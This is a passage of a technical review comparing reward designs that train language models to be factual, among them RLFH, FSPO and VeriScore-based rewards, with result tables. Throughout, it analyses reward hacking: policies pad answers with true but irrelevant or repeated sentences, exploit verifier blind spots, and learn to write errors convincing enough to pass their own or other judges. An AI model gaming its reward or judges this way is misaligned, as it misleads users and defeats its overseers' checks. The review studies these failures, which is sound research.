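The full reward reduced the estimated amount of flagged text by about 30 percent, so adding true sentences around the same errors does not fully explain its better score.

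Removing the relevance reward led to that kind of dilution. Answers grew by three quarters, approaching Wu and colleagues' 200-token limit, because the policy copied large parts of the passages. A larger share of sentences passed the classifier than before training, yet the estimated amount of flagged text per answer rose from 26 to 41. Compared with the full reward, the share of clean sentences fell and the estimated amount of flagged text more than doubled, but the summed factuality reward per answer would have risen by nearly half if sentence length stayed the same.

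One example concerns the cost of raising the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that sank off Italy. The policy trained without the relevance reward recounted the salvage and then stated the total cost of the disaster twice. The repetition is useless to a reader, but the factuality rule adds another 0.5 for it if the classifier passes it. The completeness reward probably also contributed to the copying, since it is higher for answers that cover more of the passages. Every ablation kept at least two rewards, so none shows the effect of the factuality sum alone.

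Removing the factuality reward instead made answers shorter and more direct, and the share judged error-free fell below that of the starting model. On the same question, this policy gave the cost of raising the ship as about $2 billion. In the passage, that figure is for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping, and there is no separate figure for raising the ship. The policy trained with all three rewards correctly described the $2 billion as the total, but it never mentioned that the passages lacked the figure the user had asked for. The formula has no specific reward for admitting that information is missing.

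Wu and colleagues gained some control over length by changing the relevance weight. They kept the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3, and obtained these results on the test set.

| Relevance weight | Mean length | Sentences judged error-free | Sub-sentences judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ("short") | 74.92 | 76.0% | 63.7% |
| 0.3 ("medium") | 98.66 | 81.6% | 51.3% |
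| 0.2 ("long") | 109.63 | 86.0% | 42.5% |

The formula helps explain the pattern. A true but irrelevant sentence with one comma earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice, so adding it changes the reward by −0.3 in the short setting, −0.1 in the medium one and +0.1 in the long one.

The long setting looks the most factual, and it was in most of the 30 examples that Wu and colleagues inspected, because the policy drew heavily on the passages. But part of the improvement came from diluting the flagged text with more clean sentences. Estimated as before, flagged text per answer was about 18 in both the short and medium settings, so dilution could explain the whole rise from 76.0 to 81.6 percent between them. In the long setting, flagged text fell to about 15. The share of clean sentences alone doesn't show whether a factuality reward reduced flagged text or only added clean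 text.

The restraint on padding also depends on a relevance classifier that was 69.6 percent accurate. All 20 of the mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined involved background information, so the classifier was least reliable on the sort of material a policy would use as padding. It rarely flagged a direct answer by mistake.

### Short answers from supplied passages

Wu and colleagues tested the design under favorable conditions. The human-written answers averaged about 65 words, and the supplied passages came from the sources that ASQA provides for each question. The classifier never had to search for evidence or decide between conflicting sources. In a long report, the sum of the sentence scores could grow much larger, and a designer would have to find evidence for every sentence.

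T5-large also copies much of its text from the passages, which makes its answers easier to check than those of a model that paraphrases or reasons. Wu and colleagues did not use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers, because classifiers trained on T5-large's output might not work on another model's writing. They read ChatGPT's answers themselves and found that most were concise and factual but lacked the background needed to clarify an ambiguous question. Using the method on a stronger policy would therefore probably require new annotations of that policy's mistakes.

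## RLFH and FSPO: turning verdicts on statements into token rewards (2024 and 2025)

The classifier of Wu and colleagues depended on human annotations of one model's mistakes, which might not suit a stronger policy. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), in which the policy checks its own answers against Wikipedia, so no annotators are needed. The paper was first posted in June 2024 and appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2025.

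In May 2025, Li and Ng posted a related method for reasoning models, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). It judges each sentence of the reasoning and can reverse whether training makes that sentence more or less likely.

### Checking an answer statement by statement

In RLFH, the policy writes an answer, splits it into sentences and lists the separate factual statements in each. Sentences without any are dropped. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. One sentence of the sample answer says that *Arthur's Magazine* was possibly founded in 1923 by Arthur K. Watson, a publisher of men's magazines. It contains three statements, about the date, the founder and Watson's profession.

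A search then finds passages for each statement, and the policy decides whether they support it. The label "vague" covers statements that the passages neither confirm nor refute. In the example, the passages date *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846, so 1923 is wrong. They don't mention Watson, so the other two statements are vague. The example also gives the judge the known answer to the question.

Finally, the policy rates how informative each statement is, from 1 (useless) to 5 (answers the question). Wen and colleagues added this rating because a policy could otherwise avoid penalties by refusing or writing very little.

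### From labels to token rewards

Wen and colleagues chose the numbers by hand, with separate values for the two models they trained.

| Policy | Correct | Hedged correct | Vague | Hedged wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.35 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

The informativeness ratings have their own values:

| Policy | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
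|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If f is the value of a statement's truth label and g the value of its informativeness rating, the two rewards are:

truthfulness reward for a statement = f × |g|

informativeness reward for a sentence = 1.2 × log(1 + max(−0.9, sum of g over its statements))

Multiplying by |g| penalizes an error in the direct answer more than an error in a side remark. Because of the logarithm, each extra fact in a sentence adds less to the reward than the one before.

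A text-matching algorithm finds the words that express each statement, and the last of their tokens receives the truthfulness reward. Suppose Qwen rates the statements about the magazine's date and founder 3, and the one about Watson's profession 2. The rewards are then −1.28 at "1923", −0.75 at "Watson" and −0.10 at "magazines". The sentence also gets +1.15 for informativeness, assuming a natural logarithm, so its total is −0.98. PPO spreads these rewards to earlier tokens, as it does in Fine-Grained RLHF.

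The +1.15 shows a weakness of the informativeness reward, which is the same whether the statements are true or false. For Qwen, a sentence with a single statement that answers the question receives a reward of 1.54 if the statement is correct and −1.15 if it is wrong. A refusal contains no factual statements and receives about zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing once the statement is more than 43 percent likely to be correct. With the truthfulness reward alone, the threshold would be 79 percent. For Llama, the informativeness reward lowers the threshold from 92 to 59 percent.

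The logarithm applies to each sentence separately, so it does not limit the length of the whole answer. For Qwen, two direct facts earn 1.50 for informativeness if they are in one sentence and 1.95 if they are split across two. More true sentences add to the total, although less relevant ones add less. A sentence with one true supplementary fact (rated 2) earns Qwen 0.16 in total and Llama 0.68, so the reward gives Llama a stronger incentive to include background.

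In principle, the values also reward honest hedging. Before the informativeness weight is applied, hedging raises the truthfulness value by 0.2 if the statement is wrong and lowers it by 0.1 if it is right, so hedging raises the expected value when the statement has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. However, the prompt that Wen and colleagues published has only the labels correct, vague and wrong, and its example labels the hedged statement that *Arthur's Magazine* "was likely started first" as correct. If training used this prompt, hedging made no difference to the truthfulness value.

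### Fewer errors, and usually fewer facts

Wen and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They tested the models on 256 other HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from the reading-comprehension set SQuADv2, and prompts asking for biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, extracted and checked the claims using FActScore, a standard procedure for measuring factual precision. The table shows averages before and after training.

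| Policy and test | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Questions answered | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 9.13 → 7.30 | 4.80 → 3.66 | 93% → 90% | 63.4% → 65.1% |
| Qwen, SQuADv2 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.82 → 3.55 | 97% → 96% | 81.3% → 83.0% |
| Qwen, Biography | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% | 46.7% → 52.3% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 4.57 → 6.23 | 2.44 → 2.10 | 99% → 100% | 65.2% → 71.4% |
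| Llama, SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.02 → 5.32 | 98% → 100% | 77.7% → 78.6% |
| Llama, Biography | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% | 48.7% → 55.8% |

The number of incorrect facts fell in all six cases, but the number of correct facts also fell in five. Llama on HotpotQA is the clearest success, with more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones. Qwen's gains on the two question sets are only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance with so few questions. On biographies, Qwen also refused far more often. FActScore leaves refusals out of precision, so refusing to write about obscure people raises the score even if the model's statements are no more accurate.

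The different reward values may explain part of the contrast between the models, since the reward for supplementary facts was higher for Llama. Llama's drift penalty was also five times as strong, which would have kept it closer to its original behavior.

The automatic scores agree fairly well with human ones. For biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, Qwen2.5-72B's scores correlated above 0.9 with human scores and were about four points too high on average. For PerplexityAI's biographies, the correlation was 0.74, and the automatic score was about ten points too low.

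Wen and colleagues also tested whether the placement of rewards matters by comparing rewards for each statement with rewards combined at the end of each sentence or of the whole answer.

| Reward placement | Qwen: average precision | Llama: average precision | Llama: correct / incorrect facts on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.8% | 63.9% | 4.57 / 2.44 |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 64.7% | 3.61 / 1.39 |
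| Sentence | 65.5% | 66.9% | 5.27 / 2.22 |
| Statement | 66.8% | 68.6% | 6.23 / 2.10 |

This comparison tests the effect of reward placement on factuality more directly than Fine-Grained RLHF did, because the reward models there also differed. With a single reward for the whole answer, Llama became more precise on HotpotQA by leaving out both errors and correct facts. With a reward for each statement, it stated more correct facts than before. Qwen's results are less convincing, because finer rewards also made it state fewer correct facts on all three tests.

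### When the policy grades itself

Wen and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to write false answers and approve them itself, and that people might find this hard to detect. PPO rewards only the tokens of the answer, so RLFH doesn't directly train the policy to judge leniently. But the same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts, so updates meant to improve the answers can also change the verdicts.

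*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how self-grading can fail without reference text. Gemma-3-12B judged its own solutions to school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. In three of five training runs, the share of solutions it approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, with no significant change in accuracy. It approved 54 percent of its wrong answers before training and 75 to 82 percent after those three runs. A Qwen judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the policy had learned to write errors that look convincing to other models.

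RLFH makes the judge harder to fool by giving it passages to read. A convincing invention should still get the label "vague" if the passages don't support it, and vague statements lose reward. The policy could still exploit the judge's mistakes in reading the passages, or phrase claims so that the extraction step misses them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one model family, policies exploited weaker judges sooner.

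A model may also recognize its own errors. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced wrong answers by two small Qwen3 models to mistakes in their reasoning. In nearly 70 percent of these cases, the model misstated a fact while reasoning but answered correctly when asked about that fact alone. RLFH checks each statement separately, so it could catch such errors.

Hu and colleagues also had models judge whether steps of their reasoning agreed with their other attempts at the same problem. GPT-4.1 agreed with 97 percent of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's judgments that another attempt supported a step, but with only 76 percent of its judgments that another attempt contradicted one. At least before training, this judge was more prone to false alarms than to approving its own errors. The result may not carry over to RLFH, which compares statements with documents rather than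 with other attempts.

Self-grading did not appear to hurt RLFH's results. With the current policy as judge, Llama's average precision was 68.6 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for a frozen copy of the original Llama and 67.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of judge had a much larger effect on detail. Llama's biographies contained an average of 17.3 correct facts when it judged itself, 15.1 with the frozen copy as judge and only 6.8 with Qwen.

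Those results partly address the worry about self-approval, because an outside model measured the precision, but they don't rule out some drift towards leniency. On biographies, the self-judging policy was slightly less precise than the one with the frozen judge (55.8 against 57.5 percent). The runs also made only one pass through the questions, which typically took under an hour and a half on 16 processors. Longer training would give the policy more time to find weaknesses in its own judgment.

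### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

RLFH checks the statements in an answer, while FSPO checks the reasoning that leads to the answer. Li and Ng designed FSPO after finding that reasoning models hallucinated more than comparable chat models, and published it at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). The next table gives some of the paper's scores, where higher is better. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure the share of truthful answers, and HaluEval-QA measures how often a model picks the correct answer from two candidates.

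| Chat model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Scores fell most for the models that only imitated R1's solutions. Their HaluEval-QA scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50 percent, so at 11.6 percent, many responses probably did not contain a usable choice. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training does not always increase hallucination.

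*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained with both supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning generally hallucinate less, while either method alone can introduce more hallucinations. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts this finding with Li and Ng's results and treats the effect of the full training sequence as unsettled.

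Li and Ng also give theoretical reasons why training can go wrong when only a correct final answer earns reward. When the policy's probability of success, p, is small, most samples give no learning signal and a few give a large one. In their simplified model, the standard deviation of the gradient, relative to its mean, is √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when p is 1 percent. They argue that the policy must also keep exploring unlikely answers, which increases the risk of hallucination. And a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward that could change its answer. These arguments explain why training may be unstable or get stuck, but they don't establish that such training makes false statements more common.

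### Reversing the advantage of a sentence

FSPO adds a verdict on each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence scores +1 if the supplied evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The verifier in the experiments was HHEM-2.1, a hallucination-detection model from the company Vectara. The reward for a response is:

reward = answer correctness (1 or 0) + sum of sentence verdicts / number of sentences

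Because the reward averages the verdicts, adding sentences of the same quality does not increase it, although padding a response with supported sentences can still reduce the effect of an error. A wrong answer with fully supported reasoning receives a reward of 1, the same as a right answer whose verdicts average zero.

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. FSPO then flips the sign of the advantage for a sentence's tokens if the evidence supports the sentence but the response has a negative advantage, or if the evidence contradicts the sentence but the response has a positive advantage. All other tokens keep their original advantage.

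Suppose the policy writes four responses to the question about the two magazines, each with three sentences of reasoning.

| Response | Sentence verdicts | Final answer | Reward | Advantage before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1 | Right | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | +1, −1, 0 | Right | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | Right | 1 | 0 |
| D | +1, −1, 0 | Wrong | 0 | −1.41 |

Response D correctly dates *First for Women* to 1989, wrongly dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1995, includes a neutral sentence about comparing the dates, and gives *First for Women* as the magazine that started first. Basic GRPO would make the whole response less likely. FSPO changes the advantage of the supported sentence, which gives the 1989 date, to +1.41, so training makes it more likely. The false date, the neutral sentence and the final answer keep an advantage of −1.41.

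### Where the correction disappears

Under Li and Ng's formula, a false sentence goes uncorrected when its response has an advantage of zero. This conflicts with their claim that the gradient is "strictly non-zero" whenever the evidence supports or contradicts at least one sentence. Response B, for example, dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1923 but still reaches the right answer. Its reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero and reversing the sign has no effect. The public code, nusnlp's *FSPO* (2025), has the same property because it multiplies the verdict by the advantage and reverses the sign only when the product is negative.

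A reward exactly at the mean should be fairly rare when responses vary in length and quality. But FSPO, like basic GRPO, gives no correction when all the rewards in a group are equal. That happens when the policy writes the same wrong response every time, which is the case Li and Ng set out to fix. FSPO does help when the final answers are all wrong but the reasoning varies, because the sentence verdicts can then produce different rewards where a reward for correct answers alone would not.

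The size of the correction also depends little on the sentence itself. In a group where seven responses score 1 and one scores 0, training reinforces the same true statement seven times as strongly in the response that scored 0 as in any of the others.

Neutral verdicts in FSPO leave a larger gap. They give a score of zero to connecting phrases, but also to specific claims that the evidence doesn't mention, such as the invented founder of *Arthur's Magazine*. RLFH would penalize that claim as vague. In FSPO, if the response has a positive advantage, training even makes the invention more likely, along with the rest of the neutral text.

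The policy can also raise its reward by replacing a contradicted sentence with one that can't be checked against the evidence. In a ten-sentence response, this adds 0.1. A supported sentence would add 0.2, so accuracy still earns a higher reward when the policy can produce a correct claim reliably. But when a checkable claim would have less than an even chance of being right, an uncheckable one has the higher expected reward. FSPO therefore targets contradictions of the evidence, a narrower category than unsupported content.

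### FSPO's results and a less favorable retest

Li and Ng trained three models on about 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they used ordinary GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
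| MATH-500 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 → 16.7 | 6.7 → 20.0 | 6.7 → 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 → 13.3 | 3.3 → 13.3 | 0.0 → 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The first four tests measure mathematical reasoning, and ordinary training on 8,000 mathematics problems could account for much of the improvement on them. Part of the gain on HaluEval-QA may come from learning to state a clear choice, since all three models began below 50 percent. GRPO trained on the same mixture of problems is a fairer baseline, and Li and Ng's training curves for Qwen2.5-7B-Base show FSPO ahead of it on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. FSPO also did better than a version that added the sentence verdicts to the reward without reversing any advantages,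 which suggests that the reversal itself helped.

Li and Ng also plotted response length during training, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Models trained with FSPO and GRPO wrote responses of similar length, but the FSPO responses had a higher factuality score. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement. However, the FSPO model may have shifted towards claims that the verifier tends to pass, which would also raise the score.

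HaluEval-QA accuracy improved when Li and Ng increased the number of evidence-based training questions from 1,000 to 2,000, but results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. With 8,000, accuracy on MATH-500 also fell.

Hu and colleagues later retested FSPO and found much smaller benefits. They trained FSPO and GRPO under identical settings on three other models and averaged the results of seven mathematics and hallucination tests.

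| Model | GRPO average | FSPO average | TruthfulQA: GRPO / FSPO | HaluEval-QA: GRPO / FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 | 43.9 | 19.6 / 18.7 | 51.1 / 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.3 | 63.1 | 54.5 / 49.1 | 69.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.3 | 43.6 | 40.3 / 41.1 | 69.8 / 68.9 |

FSPO beat GRPO on HotpotQA for all three models, but only by 0.9 to 1.4 points, and its training questions came from the same dataset. Results on the other two hallucination tests were mixed. Hu and colleagues were testing FSPO as a competitor to their own method and used different models, so their results don't refute the original ones. They do suggest that the large gains over untrained models in Li and Ng's table are weak evidence of what the sentence verdicts add. In separate comparisons on document-grounded answers, Li and colleagues found that both FSPO and fixed positive rewards like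 RLFH's left more answers with hallucinations than their balanced method did.

Hu and colleagues' alternative changes advantages much less. It rates each reasoning step by how well it agrees with the policy's other attempts, then multiplies the step's advantage by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so the sign never changes. Average scores were 1.7 to 3.5 points above GRPO's, though about two thirds of the largest gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Without limits on the factor, training became unstable, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 76.0 on MATH-500 instead of 85.4.

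## Rewarding the share of supported claims, with terms for detail, relevance and coverage (2025)

RLFH and FSPO learned mostly from questions with short, known answers. A request such as "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" calls for several paragraphs and has no answer key. In August 2025, a team from Meta and the University of Washington posted *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It rewards the share of an answer's claims that web searches support and adds terms for detail and relevance. In September 2025, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the searches with a list of facts prepared before training.

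### How VeriScore checks an answer

Meta's team counted claims with VeriScore, a procedure from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024). First, a language model reads each sentence of the answer, with a few neighboring sentences for context, and lists the verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with enough detail to identify it. The model should list no claims from advice, opinions or fiction. Next, a program searches Google for each claim and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A language model then decides whether the results support every part of the claim.

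VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, 55 percent were supported, 42 percent were inconclusive and fewer than 3 percent were contradicted. Most unsupported claims are therefore unconfirmed, and some are true. For example, an extensive search found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Supported claims tended to read like encyclopedia entries, while claims about someone's influence or about historical connections were hard to confirm from search snippets. A reward based on VeriScore therefore favors simple, well-documented facts over explanations.

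A later check suggests that these mistaken rejections are common. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for a training run that scores thousands of answers. Meta's team processed all the sentences and claims of an answer in parallel, using copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 GPUs, and ran the searches at the same time. This cut the average to under five seconds. For the final evaluation, they used the original version, which relies on smaller models. A policy that had only learned the quirks of the 70B model should gain little from them in that evaluation. But both versions define a claim the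 same way and look for support in search results, so a policy that exploits either feature would score well on both.

### The three terms

For a response in the required format, the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A response that does not mark its reasoning off from its answer gets a reward of −1. VeriScore checks only the answer, so false statements in the reasoning do not lower the reward unless they carry over into the answer.

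The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This addition also slightly favors longer answers. On average, another claim raises the term if it is more likely to be supported than the claims already in the answer. If 30 of 40 claims are supported, a new claim needs about a 73 percent chance of being supported. A policy that is usually wrong can therefore gain by adding claims that are still fairly likely to be unsupported, but the threshold rises as the policy improves.

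The second term rewards detail. It is logarithmic, as in RLFH, so each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The team tried weights (λ) of 0.01 and 0.1. Assuming a natural logarithm, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds 0.007 to the reward with the smaller weight and 0.067 with the larger one. In the 40-claim answer above, the larger weight lowers the threshold for adding a claim from 73 to 65 percent, which encourages some guessing.

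The judge for the third term is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It generates its own answer to the question and then judges whether the policy's answer is better. With the team's weight (μ) of 0.1, a win adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision.

### Results on six benchmarks

The team used Llama 4, a larger Meta model, to write 7,000 training questions. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 of them, using the most precise of ten sampled responses to each. They then trained it on the remaining questions with GRPO, sampling four responses to each and leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

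They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses without sampling new ones during training. The two responses in each pair differed greatly in precision but by no more than about 10 percent in length, so that the policy would not simply learn to write less.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the starting model.

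| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points. The gain came both from stating more supported facts and from making fewer unsupported claims, which fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

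DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o usually preferred the starting model's answers. The DPO pairs reflected precision alone, while this GRPO run also had the relevance term, so the result does not show that GRPO itself keeps answers more relevant. GRPO with only the precision term is a fairer comparison. It did better than DPO on all three measures, with a precision of 69.7 percent, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5 percent, which is still below even.

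GRPO's win rate also varied by benchmark. It was 65.2 percent on LongFact and 59.8 percent on biographies, but between 47.1 and 52.8 percent on the other four. GPT-4o preferred GRPO's answers least often on the difficult questions of FACTORY, even though supported claims there had more than doubled, from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer.

All these figures come from automatic judges. The team did no human evaluation and gave cost as the reason, citing an estimate of $4 per response. Human readers would be especially useful for checking the win rate, since a preference between two answers reflects style, completeness and apparent accuracy as well as relevance.

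### Taking the reward apart

The team then trained policies with different combinations of the three terms. The next table again gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
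| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision term alone accounts for the whole improvement in precision. It also raised the number of supported claims, although *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a policy rewarded only for precision will write shorter, less detailed answers. That warning better fits the supervised stage, where choosing the most precise of ten responses lowered the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 before GRPO raised it again. One likely reason for the rise is that adding reliable facts also increases precision, as long as the policy has some to add. The problem in this run was relevance, since GPT-4o preferred the starting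 model's answers more often than not.

Adding the detail term gave the highest precision in the table and the second-lowest number of unsupported claims, but the worst win rate. Precision was 4.8 points higher than with the precision term alone because the policy wrote about eight more supported claims per answer, even though it also wrote slightly more unsupported ones. When the team examined these answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

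Combining precision with relevance raised the win rate by 10.9 points over precision alone and lowered precision by 1.6 points. The main results come from this policy, whose reward has no detail term. With all three terms and the small detail weight, answers had about four more supported claims and two more unsupported ones. The larger detail weight raised supported claims to 44.2 and unsupported claims to 17.0, and the win rate fell below 50 percent again. At this weight, the relevance term could not offset the incentive to write more.

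### True facts that do not answer the question

The precision and detail terms can encourage a policy to add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment at Meta, the policy was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

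If this answer has one supported claim about Wildes and 19 about the law, its precision term is 20/21, or 0.95. If another answer attempts a biography and five of its ten claims are supported, its precision term is 5/11, or 0.45. Winning the comparison with the reference answer raises its reward only to 0.55, so GRPO would still favor the evasive answer. Because the relevance term has a weight of 0.1, it can change the ranking only when the two answers' other terms are close.

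Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore can count the same fact more than once, so repetition can also earn credit. In a sample answer about Bellevue Hospital, the trained policy gives 1736 as the founding year twice. The answer is otherwise clearly better than the starting model's, which described the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital.

They also measured how common irrelevant facts are. They retrained five factuality methods, including Meta's, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had a language model mark supported claims that did not address the prompt. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36 to 46 percent of biographies contained at least one such claim. Not counting these claims as supported lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied instructions. These drops are probably too large, because human annotators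 agreed with only 55 percent of the removals they could decide on.

In the retest, answers with more irrelevant claims scored higher on average under Meta's reward, but the retrained policy did not write noticeably more of them than the untrained model. It averaged 1.1 irrelevant claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model, and 4.4 per answer to the other instructions, compared with 4.0. The evidence that training increases irrelevant claims therefore comes mainly from Meta's own ablation.

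The retest also failed to reproduce Meta's main result, but it was much smaller than the original experiment. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about 11 percent of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters.

| Test | Precision, Meta | Precision, retest | Supported claims, Meta | Supported claims, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
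| Alpaca instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The reward barely rose during the 400 steps, so the policy had hardly begun to optimize it, and the run is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve. Training with and without the relevance term gave nearly the same results, but that term has little to correct until the policy learns to exploit the precision term.

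In the retest, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, fell from 41.6 to 23.1 percent. The supervised stage had already lowered it to 23.6 percent, so the reward was not the cause. Teaching a model to write long factual answers may make it worse at short ones, an effect that Meta's six benchmarks would not detect.

### Giving less credit for filler

Later work tries to withhold credit from unnecessary claims. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a precision reward that requires each part of an answer to be correct and necessary. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) removes trivially true sentences by checking each one against the question alone. This check should catch a sentence that restates the question, but probably not a fact about immigration law in an answer about Wildes.

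*Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical model, also describes a reward based on claim verification. An extraction model lists the claims, and a search agent labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain. The developers merge claims that mean nearly the same thing, so repeating a claim doesn't help. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, where a claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the response. The developers multiply the penalty by a factor that is close to 0 when the medical quality score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, then add the result to that score. With this training, refuted claims fell from 4.68 to 2.45 percent and uncertain ones from 3.64 to 2.07 percent, while the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. The weights may not prevent filler, because they compare a claim with the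 response's own sentences and not with the question. An off-topic fact that has a sentence to itself can therefore still receive a high weight and dilute the penalty.

### Checking answers against a prepared list of facts

Li, Wang and colleagues handled relevance differently, by deciding in advance which facts an answer should contain. Before training, their framework, KLCF, has the model answer each training question eight times. A second model extracts the claims, and a third checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become the question's checklist. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, checklists average about 11 items.

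During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow from these counts:

coverage = consistent items / all items

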